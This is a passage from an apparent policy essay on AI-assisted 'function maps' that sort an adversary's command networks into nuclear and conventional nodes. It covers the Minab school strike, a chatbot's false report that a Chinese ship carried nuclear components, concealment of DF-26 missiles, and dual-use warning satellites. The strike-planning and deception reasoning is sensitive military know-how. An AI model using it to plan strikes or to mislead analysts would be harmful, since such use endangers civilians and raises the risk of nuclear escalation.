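The attacker leaves all 83 flagged nodes alone and strikes 200 of the 917 cleared ones at random. On average this hits 200 × 5/917, or about 1.1, nuclear-serving nodes. Without the map, 200 random strikes on the whole network would hit an average of 10. By that measure, the map prevents almost nine-tenths of the damage to nuclear command.

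The chance of hitting no nuclear-serving nodes is less impressive, at about 29 percent. All five missed nodes would have to be among the 717 cleared nodes still standing after the strikes, and the chance of that is 717/917 × 716/916 × 715/915 × 714/914 × 713/913. The chance of hitting at least one nuclear-serving node is therefore about 71 percent, compared with practically 100 percent without the map.

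If, as suggested earlier, the other side's leaders grow more alarmed with each loss, the drop from ten hits to one matters most. But the map helps much less if a single loss would convince them that a disarming attack has begun.

If the map missed only one nuclear node instead of five, which would require 98 percent recall, the chance of hitting that node would be about 22 percent. The usual way to raise recall is to flag nodes on weaker evidence, which produces more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate rises to 20 percent, the map flags 239 nodes and clears 761, one of them wrongly, and 200 random strikes on the cleared nodes have a 26 percent chance of hitting that one. A map that flags nodes on weaker evidence is therefore much safer than a balanced one, but the attacker gives up 190 ordinary targets instead of 38.

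Commanders would decide whether to accept that drawback, and they might change their minds as a war went on. By July 2026, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report cited by O'Connor. After Israel used up its pre-war target list in Gaza, it turned to AI tools to generate more targets, according to a Washington Post investigation described by Air & Space Forces Magazine. It also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final decisions and follow the law. A planner who runs out of cleared nodes might likewise reconsider the flagged ones.

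A developer's overall accuracy figure could also mislead. The map in the table classifies almost 96 percent of nodes correctly (957 of 1,000). But only 5 percent of the nodes serve nuclear forces, so a map that labeled every node non-nuclear would score 95 percent while finding none of the nuclear-serving ones. Buyers should ask about recall, which is the share of nuclear-serving nodes the system finds, and about how many confirmed nodes the developer used to measure it.

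The example makes several assumptions, most of which make the map look more useful than it would be in practice. It assumes that someone has measured the recall correctly, that planners obey every flag, that each weapon hits only the node it is aimed at, and that all nuclear-serving nodes matter equally. Two more assumptions are worth quantifying.

One assumption is that the attacker strikes at random. Planners would instead pick the nodes that matter most to the enemy's conventional operations. The nuclear-serving nodes that a map misses would tend to be those that look conventional, such as a busy regional relay, so they would often be high-priority targets. Suppose each of the five missed nodes is three times as likely to be a target as an ordinary one. The attacker then hits about 3.2 of them on average and is almost certain to hit at least one. The map still helps, since an attacker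 with the same preferences and no map would hit about 27 of the 50.

The other assumption is that nothing changes after analysts finish the map. Suppose that in the first week of war, 2 percent of the correctly cleared nodes, or 18 of them, take on a nuclear role. The cleared group now contains 23 nuclear-serving nodes instead of five, and 200 random strikes on the group would hit five of them on average. In this example, a small amount of wartime rerouting does more harm than the classifier's original misses. Keeping the map current may therefore matter more than improving the software behind it, and recent experience with maintaining such records is not encouraging.

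### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182. As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, so most of what outsiders know comes from officials and other sources who spoke to journalists.

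These accounts agree that the United States carried out the strike using old information about the site. Human Rights Watch cites a New York Times report that, according to the preliminary findings, Central Command officers created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. They were attacking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that had once included the school building. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying the Washington Post's reporting, also describes a probable intelligence error.

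At least one American analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That tool was not connected to the official database from which the military develops targets. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, and the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. An automated replacement is years behind schedule.

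This was a failure to match records. One system recorded that the building had changed, another listed the target, and nothing linked the two. A function map would depend on far more such links, between records that are harder to compare.

Senior commanders also bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, according to sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency," in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

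I think this is a bigger worry for the mapping argument than the missing connection, because engineers can connect databases. A function map works only if a hurried planner gives up a useful target because of a warning on a screen. The warnings about Iran were fairly blunt, but many of a function map's warnings would be less definite, perhaps a 24 percent chance that a relay has something to do with missiles.

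It is still unclear whether AI contributed to the strike. Maven helped choose targets for the opening attack, and The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day with Claude's help, but that doesn't establish that it proposed the target of this strike. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports that in March 2026 the military was examining whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. Officials told the Times that it was "human error" regardless of what the investigation found.

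Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, also blame human analysts. They think the compound would have been on a US target list compiled over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again in the day or two before the strike. O'Connor, writing in November, cites several media reports that name over-reliance on AI as a cause, alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Both explanations could be true, since human analysts could have produced an old record that software then made easier to approve. The Pentagon has not yet published its findings, so how much AI contributed is unknown.

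There is a good case that AI could have prevented the strike. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, which software that compares old and new images might have flagged. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times they would like automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. This is sound advice for a military that wants to know whether a building is still a barracks.

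The school example applies only partly to nuclear command. The school had walls, a gate and a public listing, and the US military still missed it. A relay can start to carry nuclear traffic without any change to its buildings or public listings. Automatic checks would catch the changes that show up in pictures and public records, which are probably the easier ones to catch.

A function map can improve only if someone finds out where it was wrong, so what happened after the strike also matters. The US military normally assesses a strike in three stages. For this strike, the first two took about a week and established that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider mission. Cohen's sources say that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and that Central Command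 had restricted access to what investigators learned from interviews. A US official, however, told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on protecting civilians, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. With the school, journalists could see within days that something had gone terribly wrong, but an attacker who destroyed a relay that nuclear forces depended on might never learn of the mistake.

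### The report about a Chinese ship

In a different kind of failure that spring, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military, warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN disclosed the episode in September, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, and the chatbot got the cargo wrong.

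The military began planning to intercept the ship. Two sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two others said that military aircraft were in the air, according to the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war." CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying.

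The error was caught late, though before anyone boarded, when it emerged that a chatbot had produced the report. It is less clear who discovered this. The Jerusalem Post credits a special operations analyst, but it also describes an analyst using the chatbot. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) also says that a Special Operations Command analyst generated the report with a language model, so the person who found the problem may also have caused it.

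The chatbot had drawn a conclusion about a nuclear weapons programme from a list of cargo. Building a function map would require the same sort of inference hundreds of times, such as from an antenna to a nuclear role. One bad answer doesn't show how often such systems fail, but it does show that a false nuclear label can get a long way through a large organisation before anyone asks where it came from.

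Part of the reason may be how people treat these tools. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school that found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. They relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender." The Arms Control Association similarly worries that AI in the many systems that feed nuclear command may give leaders false confidence in the information they see.

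In the 1,000-node example, a false alarm did little harm because it only made the attacker spare an ordinary target. The false alarm about the Chinese ship nearly led American forces to board a vessel belonging to another nuclear power. A false nuclear label is fairly harmless while everyone uses the map only to decide what to spare, but it can be dangerous once someone uses it to decide where to act.

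A partial remedy is to keep a record with each label of the evidence behind it, including the evidence's date and source and whether a person or a program drew the conclusion. The record wouldn't make the label more accurate. But if the ship report had included one, its first readers could have seen that the nuclear claim came from a chatbot's reading of a manifest, and asked someone to reread the manifest before the aircraft took off.

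## Can an adversary hide or disguise nuclear functions?

As far as anyone has reported, nobody was trying to mislead the United States about the school in Minab or the Chinese ship's cargo. Analysts mapping a rival's nuclear command would also have to deal with the rival's attempts to mislead them.

A state might make its nuclear missiles look conventional to keep an enemy from picking them out and destroying them. It might also make its conventional missiles look nuclear, if the enemy will hold back for fear of hitting something nuclear.

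Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, describes confusion in both directions between nuclear and conventional weapons. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped about 80 coastal-defence cruise missiles to Cuba, along with nuclear warheads for them. American intelligence spotted the missiles but judged them conventional, so the US military drew up invasion plans that badly underestimated the island's defences. In 1948, during the Berlin blockade, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Europe and called them "atomic-capable" in press releases, although those aircraft lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs.

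It can be hard to tell whether a state means to cause such confusion. According to the study's conclusions (also published separately by the Carnegie Endowment, 2020), many of North Korea's regional missiles may be able to carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, but the country probably has enough nuclear material to arm only a small fraction of them. An attacker would have to work out which ones. It is unclear whether North Korea planned this or merely benefits from it.

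### The DF-26

China's DF-26 ballistic missile has a range of about 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach American bases on Guam. Crews launch it from a large truck and can arm it with a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 300 launchers in eight brigades, and perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for the missile. Most DF-26s therefore probably have conventional missions.

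Two Chinese military researchers, Wang Changqin and Fang Guangming, described the DF-26's swappable warhead in a newspaper in 2015. Pollack and LaFoy, in *China's DF-26*, quote their slogan, "change the warhead, not the missile," and support it with pictures from Chinese television. The DF-26's nose cover is a hinged lid attached to the truck, which the crew can open and close repeatedly to reach the warhead, while the covers of comparable Chinese missiles split and fall off just before launch. A 2017 Chinese television report describes a brigade firing conventional missiles, moving, reloading and preparing for a nuclear counterstrike in one exercise. The US Defense Intelligence Agency has also published a photograph of the lid and calls the swappable warhead "unique among China's nuclear capable systems," according to The Washington Times.

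Nobody outside China seems to know how freely crews could swap warheads in a war. Jordan Wilson, who worked for a US congressional commission, read the 2015 article as meaning only that China could assign the trucks to either nuclear or conventional brigades. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the special equipment, software and staff needed for the nuclear mission make swapping harder. China also probably stores nearly all its warheads away from the launchers. In September 2025 it paraded a conventional version, the DF-26D, so at least some of the missiles may have a fixed role.

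Even so, attacking them would be risky. Suppose that in a crisis China has put nuclear warheads on 100 of the 300 launchers, and that nothing visible sets those launchers apart. An attack on three launchers picked at random would have about a 70 percent chance of hitting at least one nuclear-armed missile. With ten launchers, the chance would be 98 percent. The United States would be much more likely to avoid hitting nuclear-armed missiles if China gave all the warheads to three brigades and American intelligence knew which three.

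A nuclear-armed DF-26 may be visibly distinguishable from a conventional one. HotAir's *Why China Has Not Acted on Western Warnings* (2025), an excerpt from a longer article, suggests that the nuclear-armed version would probably have different support vehicles nearby, but adds that China's efforts to conceal its launchers during a war could easily lead American analysts to confuse the two.

### Strategy, thrift or habit

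The Diplomat's *China's Dual-Capable Missiles* describes the DF-26's ambiguity as deliberate, meant to make the United States hesitate. Caitlin Talmadge, an American political scientist, has similarly argued that Beijing probably sees an advantage in the links between its nuclear and conventional forces. *China's Theater-Range, Dual-Capable Delivery Systems* (Andrews and Anderson, 2024), a US National Defense University study, concludes that China probably sees its nuclear forces as a way to shield its conventional operations, and that its secrecy creates uncertainty among opponents that China can exploit.

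Andrews and Anderson interviewed 39 American officials and outside experts, and also asked them to play a Chinese commander in a war scenario. This is a reasonable way to learn what American specialists expect, but it is weak evidence of what Chinese planners had in mind. The shielding Andrews and Anderson describe also comes largely from the threat of nuclear strikes, and China could make that threat without mixing any of its nuclear and conventional launchers.

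Chinese authors writing about dual-use missiles mostly discuss saving money and flexibility. Logan (2021), in *China's Missile Forces*, cites Sun Kuaiji of China's National Defense University, who praised the missiles' "resource savings." Wang and Fang pointed out that China had few nuclear weapons, so a last-minute change of warhead let the same missile serve both nuclear and conventional roles. The savings can be large, since a state that wants to deliver both kinds of warhead over the same distance can develop and maintain one missile instead of two. Popular Science's *China's ambiguous missile strategy is risky* suggests that both cost and deterrence played a part.

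Logan himself attributes China's mixing of nuclear and conventional missile forces to organisational causes. He finds that Chinese reports on missile training emphasise the operational benefits of integration, while Chinese analysts have paid little attention to the risk of escalation. If the mixing were meant to frighten the United States, one would expect someone to have discussed how it would do so. This inference is fair but not strong, because China is so secretive about nuclear matters.

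Ignorance of the danger can no longer explain why China mixes nuclear and conventional forces. According to the excerpt in HotAir, Fiona Cunningham, a specialist on Chinese nuclear strategy, now finds that China's nuclear community is well aware of the danger. Yet the Pentagon estimates that the number of DF-26 launchers has grown from 18 in 2018 to about 300. The Chinese chapter in the Carnegie volume attributed the mixing mainly to engineering and logistical convenience. China may have come to value the ambiguity since then, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it has.

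If China mixes its forces mainly to save money, it might separate some of them once it had more money or took the risk more seriously. If it wants the ambiguity, it will try to restore any ambiguity that a function map removes. Logan adds that misjudging China's motive is dangerous, because American officials who think China has planned for the risks of mixing may attempt riskier operations.

### How an adversary could mislead the map

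An adversary's simplest method is to move its missiles. Acton believes China bases most of its nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, but their wartime deployment areas may overlap. An analyst who knows which garrison is nuclear could still lose track of which launchers are nuclear once they leave it. The Pentagon's 2019 report on China made the same point about missiles that disperse to hiding places.

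An adversary can also disguise trucks. In 2015 a Chinese artillery brigade moving between regions camouflaged its vehicles as postal trucks. Decoys give analysts false objects to find. A decoy that only has to look right in a photograph is fairly cheap, but one that also has to move, give off heat and transmit like a real launcher is not.

Radio silence deprives analysts of the traffic patterns that might reveal a relay's role. Shared facilities are even harder to deal with, because there may be nothing hidden to uncover. If one command post directs both nuclear and conventional missiles, a planner who knows this must still choose between striking it, which risks nuclear escalation, and leaving it able to direct conventional attacks.

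An adversary can feed false data to the other side's analysts. It might send meaningless messages through an ordinary relay whenever its missile units hold exercises, or let a misleading construction document leak. If it does this for years in peacetime, software trained on the data will learn the wrong pattern.

Concealment can confuse analysts even when deception isn't the aim. In April and May 2024, China put covers over more than 30 missile silos at Yumen, in its northern desert. Kristensen and colleagues think the covers hid repairs, because they were too low for anyone to load a missile underneath and because US intelligence had reported faulty silo lids. Without that report, analysts would have found pictures of the covers much harder to interpret.

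All these methods have drawbacks. A relay cannot pass on orders while it stays silent, and a nuclear commander who shares a bunker with conventional staff may be killed by a bomb meant for them. A government that worries that its launch orders might not get through therefore has reasons not to hide everything.

### Why deception is worse than ordinary error

Suppose American software is trained to recognise nuclear-armed DF-26s by their support vehicles. In peacetime tests, it correctly flags 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the conventional launchers (both figures are invented). Planners attack only the launchers it does not flag. The table assumes 100 nuclear-armed launchers and 200 conventional ones.

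| Situation | Launchers open to attack | Nuclear-armed among them | Risk per launcher attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 300 | 100 | 33% |
| Software works as tested | 190 | 10 | 5% |
| China gives half the nuclear launchers conventional support vehicles | 230 | 50 | 22% |
| China does this for all 100, and gives 100 conventional launchers the nuclear vehicles | 190 | 90 | 47% |

In the last row, planners would do better to pick launchers at random than to use the software. Ordinary error can't make the software worse than random choice, because smoke or a faulty camera spoils pictures of nuclear and conventional launchers alike. At worst, the software becomes useless and the risk goes back to 33 percent. Deception can do more harm because it concentrates the errors on the launchers that planners most need to identify.

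The developer would still report 90 percent recall, because the test used launchers that analysts had seen before anyone switched the vehicles. Deception widens the existing gap between measured and true recall, since a sensible adversary would save its best disguises for a war, leaving analysts no earlier examples to learn from. In the 1,000-node example, the number of missed nodes could rise from five to 20 without changing the test score.

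A partial defence against disguise is to check several clues that are hard to fake together. China could swap the support vehicles quickly, but it would be harder to change the vehicles, guards, radio traffic and route from the warhead store consistently and at the same time. Software that compares all of these might detect that a supposedly conventional launcher had come by the route from the warhead store. How well this would work depends on whether AI is more useful for detecting such inconsistencies or for avoiding them.

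### Geist's argument

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks the many strategists who expect better sensors and AI to defeat concealment are probably wrong. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) wrote in *Military Deception* that "technologies of misdirection are winning." Geist's book *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) develops the idea and argues that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts him with writers who think a race for superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike.

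In a review of *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Lin (2025) points out that more data won't remove the uncertainty, partly because some of the data will be wrong, perhaps planted by an enemy. To decide which data to ignore, analysts need a theory that doesn't come from the data. For example, a relay that goes quiet may be broken, in reserve or under orders not to transmit, and recording more hours of silence won't show which.

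The other reason comes from theoretical computer science. Many arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. Extra readings rule out some arrangements, but software has to reconcile each reading with all the others, and Geist argues that this work can grow faster than the available computing power. Lin notes that this result applies to the worst case. Ordinary cases may be manageable, and an approximate answer may be good enough if the designers' assumptions are sound.

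The computing argument seems weaker here than the argument about bad data, which would be a problem however much time analysts had. Nobody has proved that the computing problems involved have no fast general solution. Limits on computing also matter most when time is short, as in a wartime hunt for mobile missiles. Analysts could spend years in peacetime mapping the functions of fixed sites, and would have to hurry only when updating the map during a war.

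Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Another review of his book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), describes its "fog-of-war machines", which combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. The hider has the advantage of knowing its own forces. China could train a classifier on its own network, see which nuclear relays it flagged, and change their behaviour until it no longer flagged them. The United States couldn't run the same experiment because it doesn't know which relays are nuclear.

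Recent evidence supports Geist on function more than on location. Kristensen and colleagues used open sources and commercial satellite images for their 2026 survey, which lists map coordinates for China's land-based missile brigades. It describes three fields with a total of 320 new silos, and tunnels that China was still digging in March 2026. They say China's standard base designs make this work easier. Hiding large fixed sites has become very difficult, even from researchers without spy satellites.

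Finding the silos doesn't reveal what is inside them. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them with missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched pictures from several satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading. They can't confirm from those pictures which silos hold missiles, and it is also unclear whether the missiles carry warheads in peacetime. The US government has better sensors and may well know more. But analysts building a function map would have the same problem with relays and command posts, because they would have to work out what each site does as well as where it is, with even less to look at.

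Military AI has improved since Geist's book came out, and the American and Chinese systems described in the previous section sort through imagery and reports far faster than people can. But nobody seems to have published a test of such software against a state that was disguising its nuclear command.

Geist's argument is mainly about disarming strikes, however, which succeed only if the attacker finds almost every weapon. A map that planners use to spare nuclear command can miss some nodes and still prevent a good deal of damage. The map could therefore be useful even if Geist is right about hiding, as long as the adversary's disguises don't produce the case in the bottom row of the table.

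### What the adversary does when it finds out

Lin thinks it is absurd to expect a nuclear state to do nothing while its forces become easier to find. When missile defences threatened ballistic missiles, states added multiple warheads and devices to help them get through. When radar exposed bombers, air forces jammed it, dropped foil strips to confuse it and flew low. A state that learned of a function map would presumably react too.

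An adversary might learn about the map from a spy or a leak, or by observing the strikes. If bombs destroy every relay in a district except one, the adversary can guess why that one was spared. Its response depends on what it thinks the map is for.

If the adversary thinks the attacker is preparing to disarm it, it will make nuclear nodes look conventional, as in the lower rows of the table. The map then misses more of them, and the attacker hits more of them by accident. If the adversary thinks the attacker is trying to spare nuclear command, it has a reason to use nuclear command to shelter conventional forces. It could send conventional orders through the surviving relay, or park conventional launchers beside nuclear ones. The map would still be accurate, but a relay that used to serve only nuclear forces would now be dual-use, and the attacker would have a military reason to destroy it.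 Either way, the map could leave nuclear and conventional forces more entangled than before.

This feedback has limits because a state needs years to lay new cables or build command posts, even if a brigade can move its trucks overnight. Leaders may also distrust their own officers too much to scatter nuclear warheads among conventional units. Kristensen and colleagues think Xi Jinping's purge of senior commanders makes it unlikely that China would hand warheads over to the military in normal circumstances. Each of China's regional missile bases has a special unit to store and transport the warheads. Tighter control is likely to leave more signs for an analyst to find.

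### When a state would mark its nuclear command

However, a government that doesn't want its nuclear command bombed by mistake has a reason to show the enemy where it is, or at least to separate it from everything else. Logan advises China to give its nuclear and conventional missiles separate lines of command and communications, and to keep conventional missiles away from the bases that control its intercontinental ones. The Carnegie Endowment recommends private talks in which the United States, China and Russia would explain visible differences between their nuclear and conventional weapons, such as different support vehicles.

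The catch is that the same information helps an enemy who wants to destroy nuclear forces. Let *d* be the chance, in the state's own estimation, that the enemy would use the markings in this way. Let *B* be the benefit of having nuclear command spared if the enemy respects the markings, after subtracting any protection that conventional forces lose. Let *L* be the extra loss if the enemy exploits them. Marking makes sense when

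(1 − *d*) × *B* > *d* × *L*

If the loss would be nine times the benefit, the state should mark its nuclear command only if it estimates that *d* is below 10 percent. If the loss and benefit would be equal, the threshold is 50 percent.

For an early-warning radar whose purpose is well known, *L* is close to zero because marking it reveals nothing new. For mobile missiles and the links that might lead an enemy to them, *L* could be very large. The reply is therefore strongest for well-known nodes like the radar, where a map is least needed.

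A state has more reason to make its nuclear and conventional weapons visibly different if it is confident that its nuclear forces would survive even after an enemy had located them. The Carnegie recommendations make the same point, and suggest that talks about visible differences may have to wait for arms control that reduces the threat to nuclear forces. Kristensen and colleagues put China's growing arsenal at about 620 warheads, and suggest that a larger force could make Chinese leaders less worried about survival and less likely to overreact. The DF-26D was the first version of the DF-26 that China had shown in public with its own letter, which could be a small step towards telling the versions apart. So far, though, the larger arsenal has come with many more dual-use launchers.

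The enemy also has to believe the markings. The United States took its B-1B bombers off nuclear duty in 1994 and later modified them so they couldn't carry nuclear weapons. When it flew them near North Korea in 2017, Pyongyang still called one of the exercises a "nuclear bomb dropping drill." If a state labeled its nuclear sites, the enemy would have the opposite suspicion, that some of the labels were there to protect conventional headquarters. A separate base with its own cables is more convincing than a label because it costs much more, but that cost is one reason states built dual-use systems.

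## If the map were right, could strikes spare nuclear command?

Even if a function map were right about every node, planners would still have to decide which ones to strike. A planner who learns that a relay serves only nuclear forces can easily cross it off the target list, because destroying it wouldn't help in the conventional war. But many of the most tempting targets serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so planners would still have a reason to strike them.

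People often use "precision" to mean both accuracy, which is how close a weapon lands to its aim point, and discrimination, which is whether the attack spares nuclear functions. Better guidance improves only accuracy. A bomb that goes through the chosen window of a command post is accurate, but the strike is not discriminate if the post also passes orders to nuclear missiles. A jammer can block radio signals across an entire valley and still be discriminate, as long as no nuclear unit there uses the same frequency.

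### Conventional targets and their nuclear neighbours

The simplest target is a node that serves only conventional forces. If planners were going to strike it anyway, identifying it correctly changes nothing. The map helps when they can choose between targets. Suppose a planner could silence an air-defence brigade by destroying either of two relays, one of which also serves nuclear missiles. With a correct map, the planner picks the other relay and still silences the brigade.

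A correct map would also prevent some cases of mistaken identity. Acton and colleagues worry that if Moscow put bombers in the air to protect its nuclear forces, the United States might mistake them for aircraft on a conventional raid and attack them. A map of fixed sites wouldn't help much with bombers in flight, but it would help prevent the same kind of mistake about a bunker.

A nuclear-only node next to a conventional target is a little harder to spare. Planners have no reason to hit it on purpose, but they could hit it by accident. Some Chinese missile bases are responsible for both nuclear and conventional brigades, so command equipment for the two may stand side by side. Planners then need the map to know what to avoid and an accurate weapon to avoid it.

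Suppose a nuclear bunker stands 60 metres from a conventional radar, and a bomb damages anything within 20 metres of where it lands. The bomb can harm the bunker only if it misses the radar by more than 40 metres. Engineers measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of all weapons land. If the misses follow the usual bell curve, the chance of missing by more than *r* metres is ½ raised to the power (*r*/CEP)². The chance of missing by more than 40 metres is therefore about 29 percent with a CEP of 30 metres, but about 1 in 65,000 with a CEP of 10 metres. Both figures overstate the danger to the bunker, since most of these misses would go in other directions. With the more accurate weapon, a jammed guidance system or a mistyped coordinate is a much greater danger than ordinary scatter.

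Accuracy doesn't help if the radar and the bunker share a generator or a cable trench. With a map that includes those connections, the planner might choose to hit the radar's antenna and leave its power supply alone.

A strike near a state's nuclear command can frighten that state even if the command is not hit. In May 2025 India struck Pakistan's Nur Khan air base, home to the tankers that refuel Pakistani fighters. According to The Week's *Indian strike on Rawalpindi's Nur Khan air base alarmed US* (2025), the base is near the headquarters of the organisation that oversees and protects Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. An American official told the New York Times that Pakistan's deepest fear was an attack that decapitated its nuclear command.

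### When the label is "both"

A dual-use node serves both conventional and nuclear forces. Even if the map labels it correctly, there may be no way to strike only its conventional function. The planner can leave a useful target alone or accept some risk of nuclear escalation.

The map helps little with this choice, as a crude calculation shows. Suppose destroying a relay would save 2,000 lives in the conventional war, and nuclear use would kill a million people. Counting only lives, the strike is worthwhile if it raises the chance of nuclear use by less than 0.2 percentage points. No intelligence service can reliably tell a 0.1 percent risk from a 1 percent risk. A map of the network doesn't narrow that range much, because the risk depends mostly on how the other side's leaders would react.

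In recent wars, attackers have targeted well-known dual-use systems. *Parameters to Assess Escalation Risks in Space* (Raju, 2025) describes two Ukrainian drone attacks in May 2024 on early-warning radars that form part of Russia's nuclear deterrent. The attacks worried American officials, who cautioned Ukraine. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with 117 drones in Operation Spider Web. The apparent targets were aircraft that had been launching cruise missiles at Ukraine, but *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 13 of the disabled bombers could also carry nuclear weapons.

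Iran did something similar on the first day of its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, when it damaged a very large American-made warning radar in Qatar, according to The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. The radar stands at Al Udeid, a major US base, and The Aviationist (2026) describes it as part of the Gulf's wider missile-warning system.

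None of these attacks led to nuclear use, which is some evidence that leaders don't use nuclear weapons whenever they lose a radar or a bomber. But neither Ukraine nor Iran has nuclear weapons, so Russia and the United States had little reason to think the attacker was preparing for a nuclear strike. The cases show that states at war will hit such targets, but they are weak evidence of what would happen between two nuclear powers.

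### A warning satellite in a war over Taiwan

American early-warning satellites are probably the clearest example of a dual-use target. The current system has six satellites in geostationary orbit, plus sensors on other satellites in elongated orbits, according to SIPRI's *The Role of Space Systems in Nuclear Deterrence* (2023). The first generation, in the 1970s, looked for Soviet nuclear missiles. In the 1980s the United States adapted the system to track shorter-range missiles too, and it now alerts regional missile defences.

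In a war over Taiwan, China could have reason to attack these satellites to stop American interceptors from shooting down its conventional missiles, the same reason Acton gives for Russia in a European war. *Escalation Risks at the Space–Nuclear Nexus* (Raju and Wan, 2024) reports that the Pentagon has said it fears such an attack in a "regional military conflict." Acton argues that even limited strikes on warning systems could undermine America's ability to watch for a nuclear attack.

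As in the European case, the attacker would learn nothing new from a perfect map. More accurate weapons wouldn't help either, because the same sensor detects both conventional and nuclear missiles, and China can't blind it to the conventional ones without also blinding it to the nuclear ones.

Communications satellites are slightly easier to attack selectively. A jammer aimed at ground terminals affects only the receivers within its range, so it could cut off a fleet near Taiwan and leave missile bases in North Dakota connected. Jamming the satellite's own receiver, or destroying the satellite, could cut off both.

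In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin describes an AI authorised to attack, on its own, satellites that guide conventional weapons. The AI could follow its instructions correctly and still destroy a satellite that also supports nuclear forces. Such an attack wouldn't obviously break the commitments governments have made to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, such as the one Presidents Biden and Xi stressed in 2024.

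Engineers could give this AI a correct function map and forbid it to attack any satellite labelled "both." That would protect nuclear command, but it might also rule out many of the best targets. In Defense One's *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (2021), Acton and Thomas MacDonald write that most, if not all, nuclear command satellites also support non-nuclear missions. The engineers could instead penalize attacks on these satellites, so that the AI makes them only when the military gain is large. But someone would have to guess at the nuclear risk months before the crisis to set the penalty. Lin says that AI is safer in nuclear matters when the stakes are small and people have time to review its output. The stakes in attacking a warning satellite are large, and in a fast-moving war people probably wouldn't have time to review the AI's decision.

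Governments could instead agree in peacetime to stay away from each other's most important satellites. Acton and MacDonald propose that the United States, China and Russia keep their spacecraft at least 430 miles from one another's high-altitude satellites, with 24 hours' notice of any exception. They admit this wouldn't stop a determined attacker, though it would give the target time to try to move. 19FortyFive, a defence website, thinks it is asking a lot of military commanders to treat critical enemy equipment as off limits. RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, warns that Beijing may see a promise to spare nuclear command satellites as a better deal for Washington, which has more to protect in space.

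### Doing less damage

If planners won't leave a dual-use node alone, they could interfere with it temporarily. Durkalec and colleagues suggest that a state facing conventional defeat might temporarily disrupt enemy command systems, including nuclear ones, instead of carrying out a limited nuclear strike. Unlike destroying a satellite, jamming it is reversible, because the attacker can switch off the jammer.

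How much this helps depends on what the node does. Losing a communications satellite for ten minutes delays messages. A warning satellite that drops out for that long could miss a launch if no other satellite covers the area, because an intercontinental missile's engines burn for only about three to five minutes. Raju adds that the victim may not know how long the interference will last, and may not assume it is temporary.

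Interference can also be less discriminate than a bomb. Raju notes that the February 2022 cyberattack on the Viasat satellite network, which several governments attributed to Russia, affected users in several countries as well as the Ukrainian military. A laser may sound gentler than a bomb, but it can permanently damage a satellite's components.

An attacker could also spare the shared node and strike the conventional forces that use it. In the Taiwan example, China could leave the warning satellites alone and attack the interceptor batteries they alert. For dual-use nodes, a function map could help most with this option, because analysts can trace the lines that leave a shared node and see which lead only to conventional units.

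However, this usually takes more attacks. If a satellite alerts four batteries, and an attack on each has an independent 80 percent chance of success, the chance of silencing all four is only 41 percent (0.8⁴). The batteries can also move and shoot back. An attacker with enough missiles may strike both the warning system and the batteries. Iran damaged the warning radar in Qatar and also seems to have struck a radar site in Saudi Arabia, where The War Zone reports a badly charred tent that had once sheltered the radar of a nearby interceptor battery.

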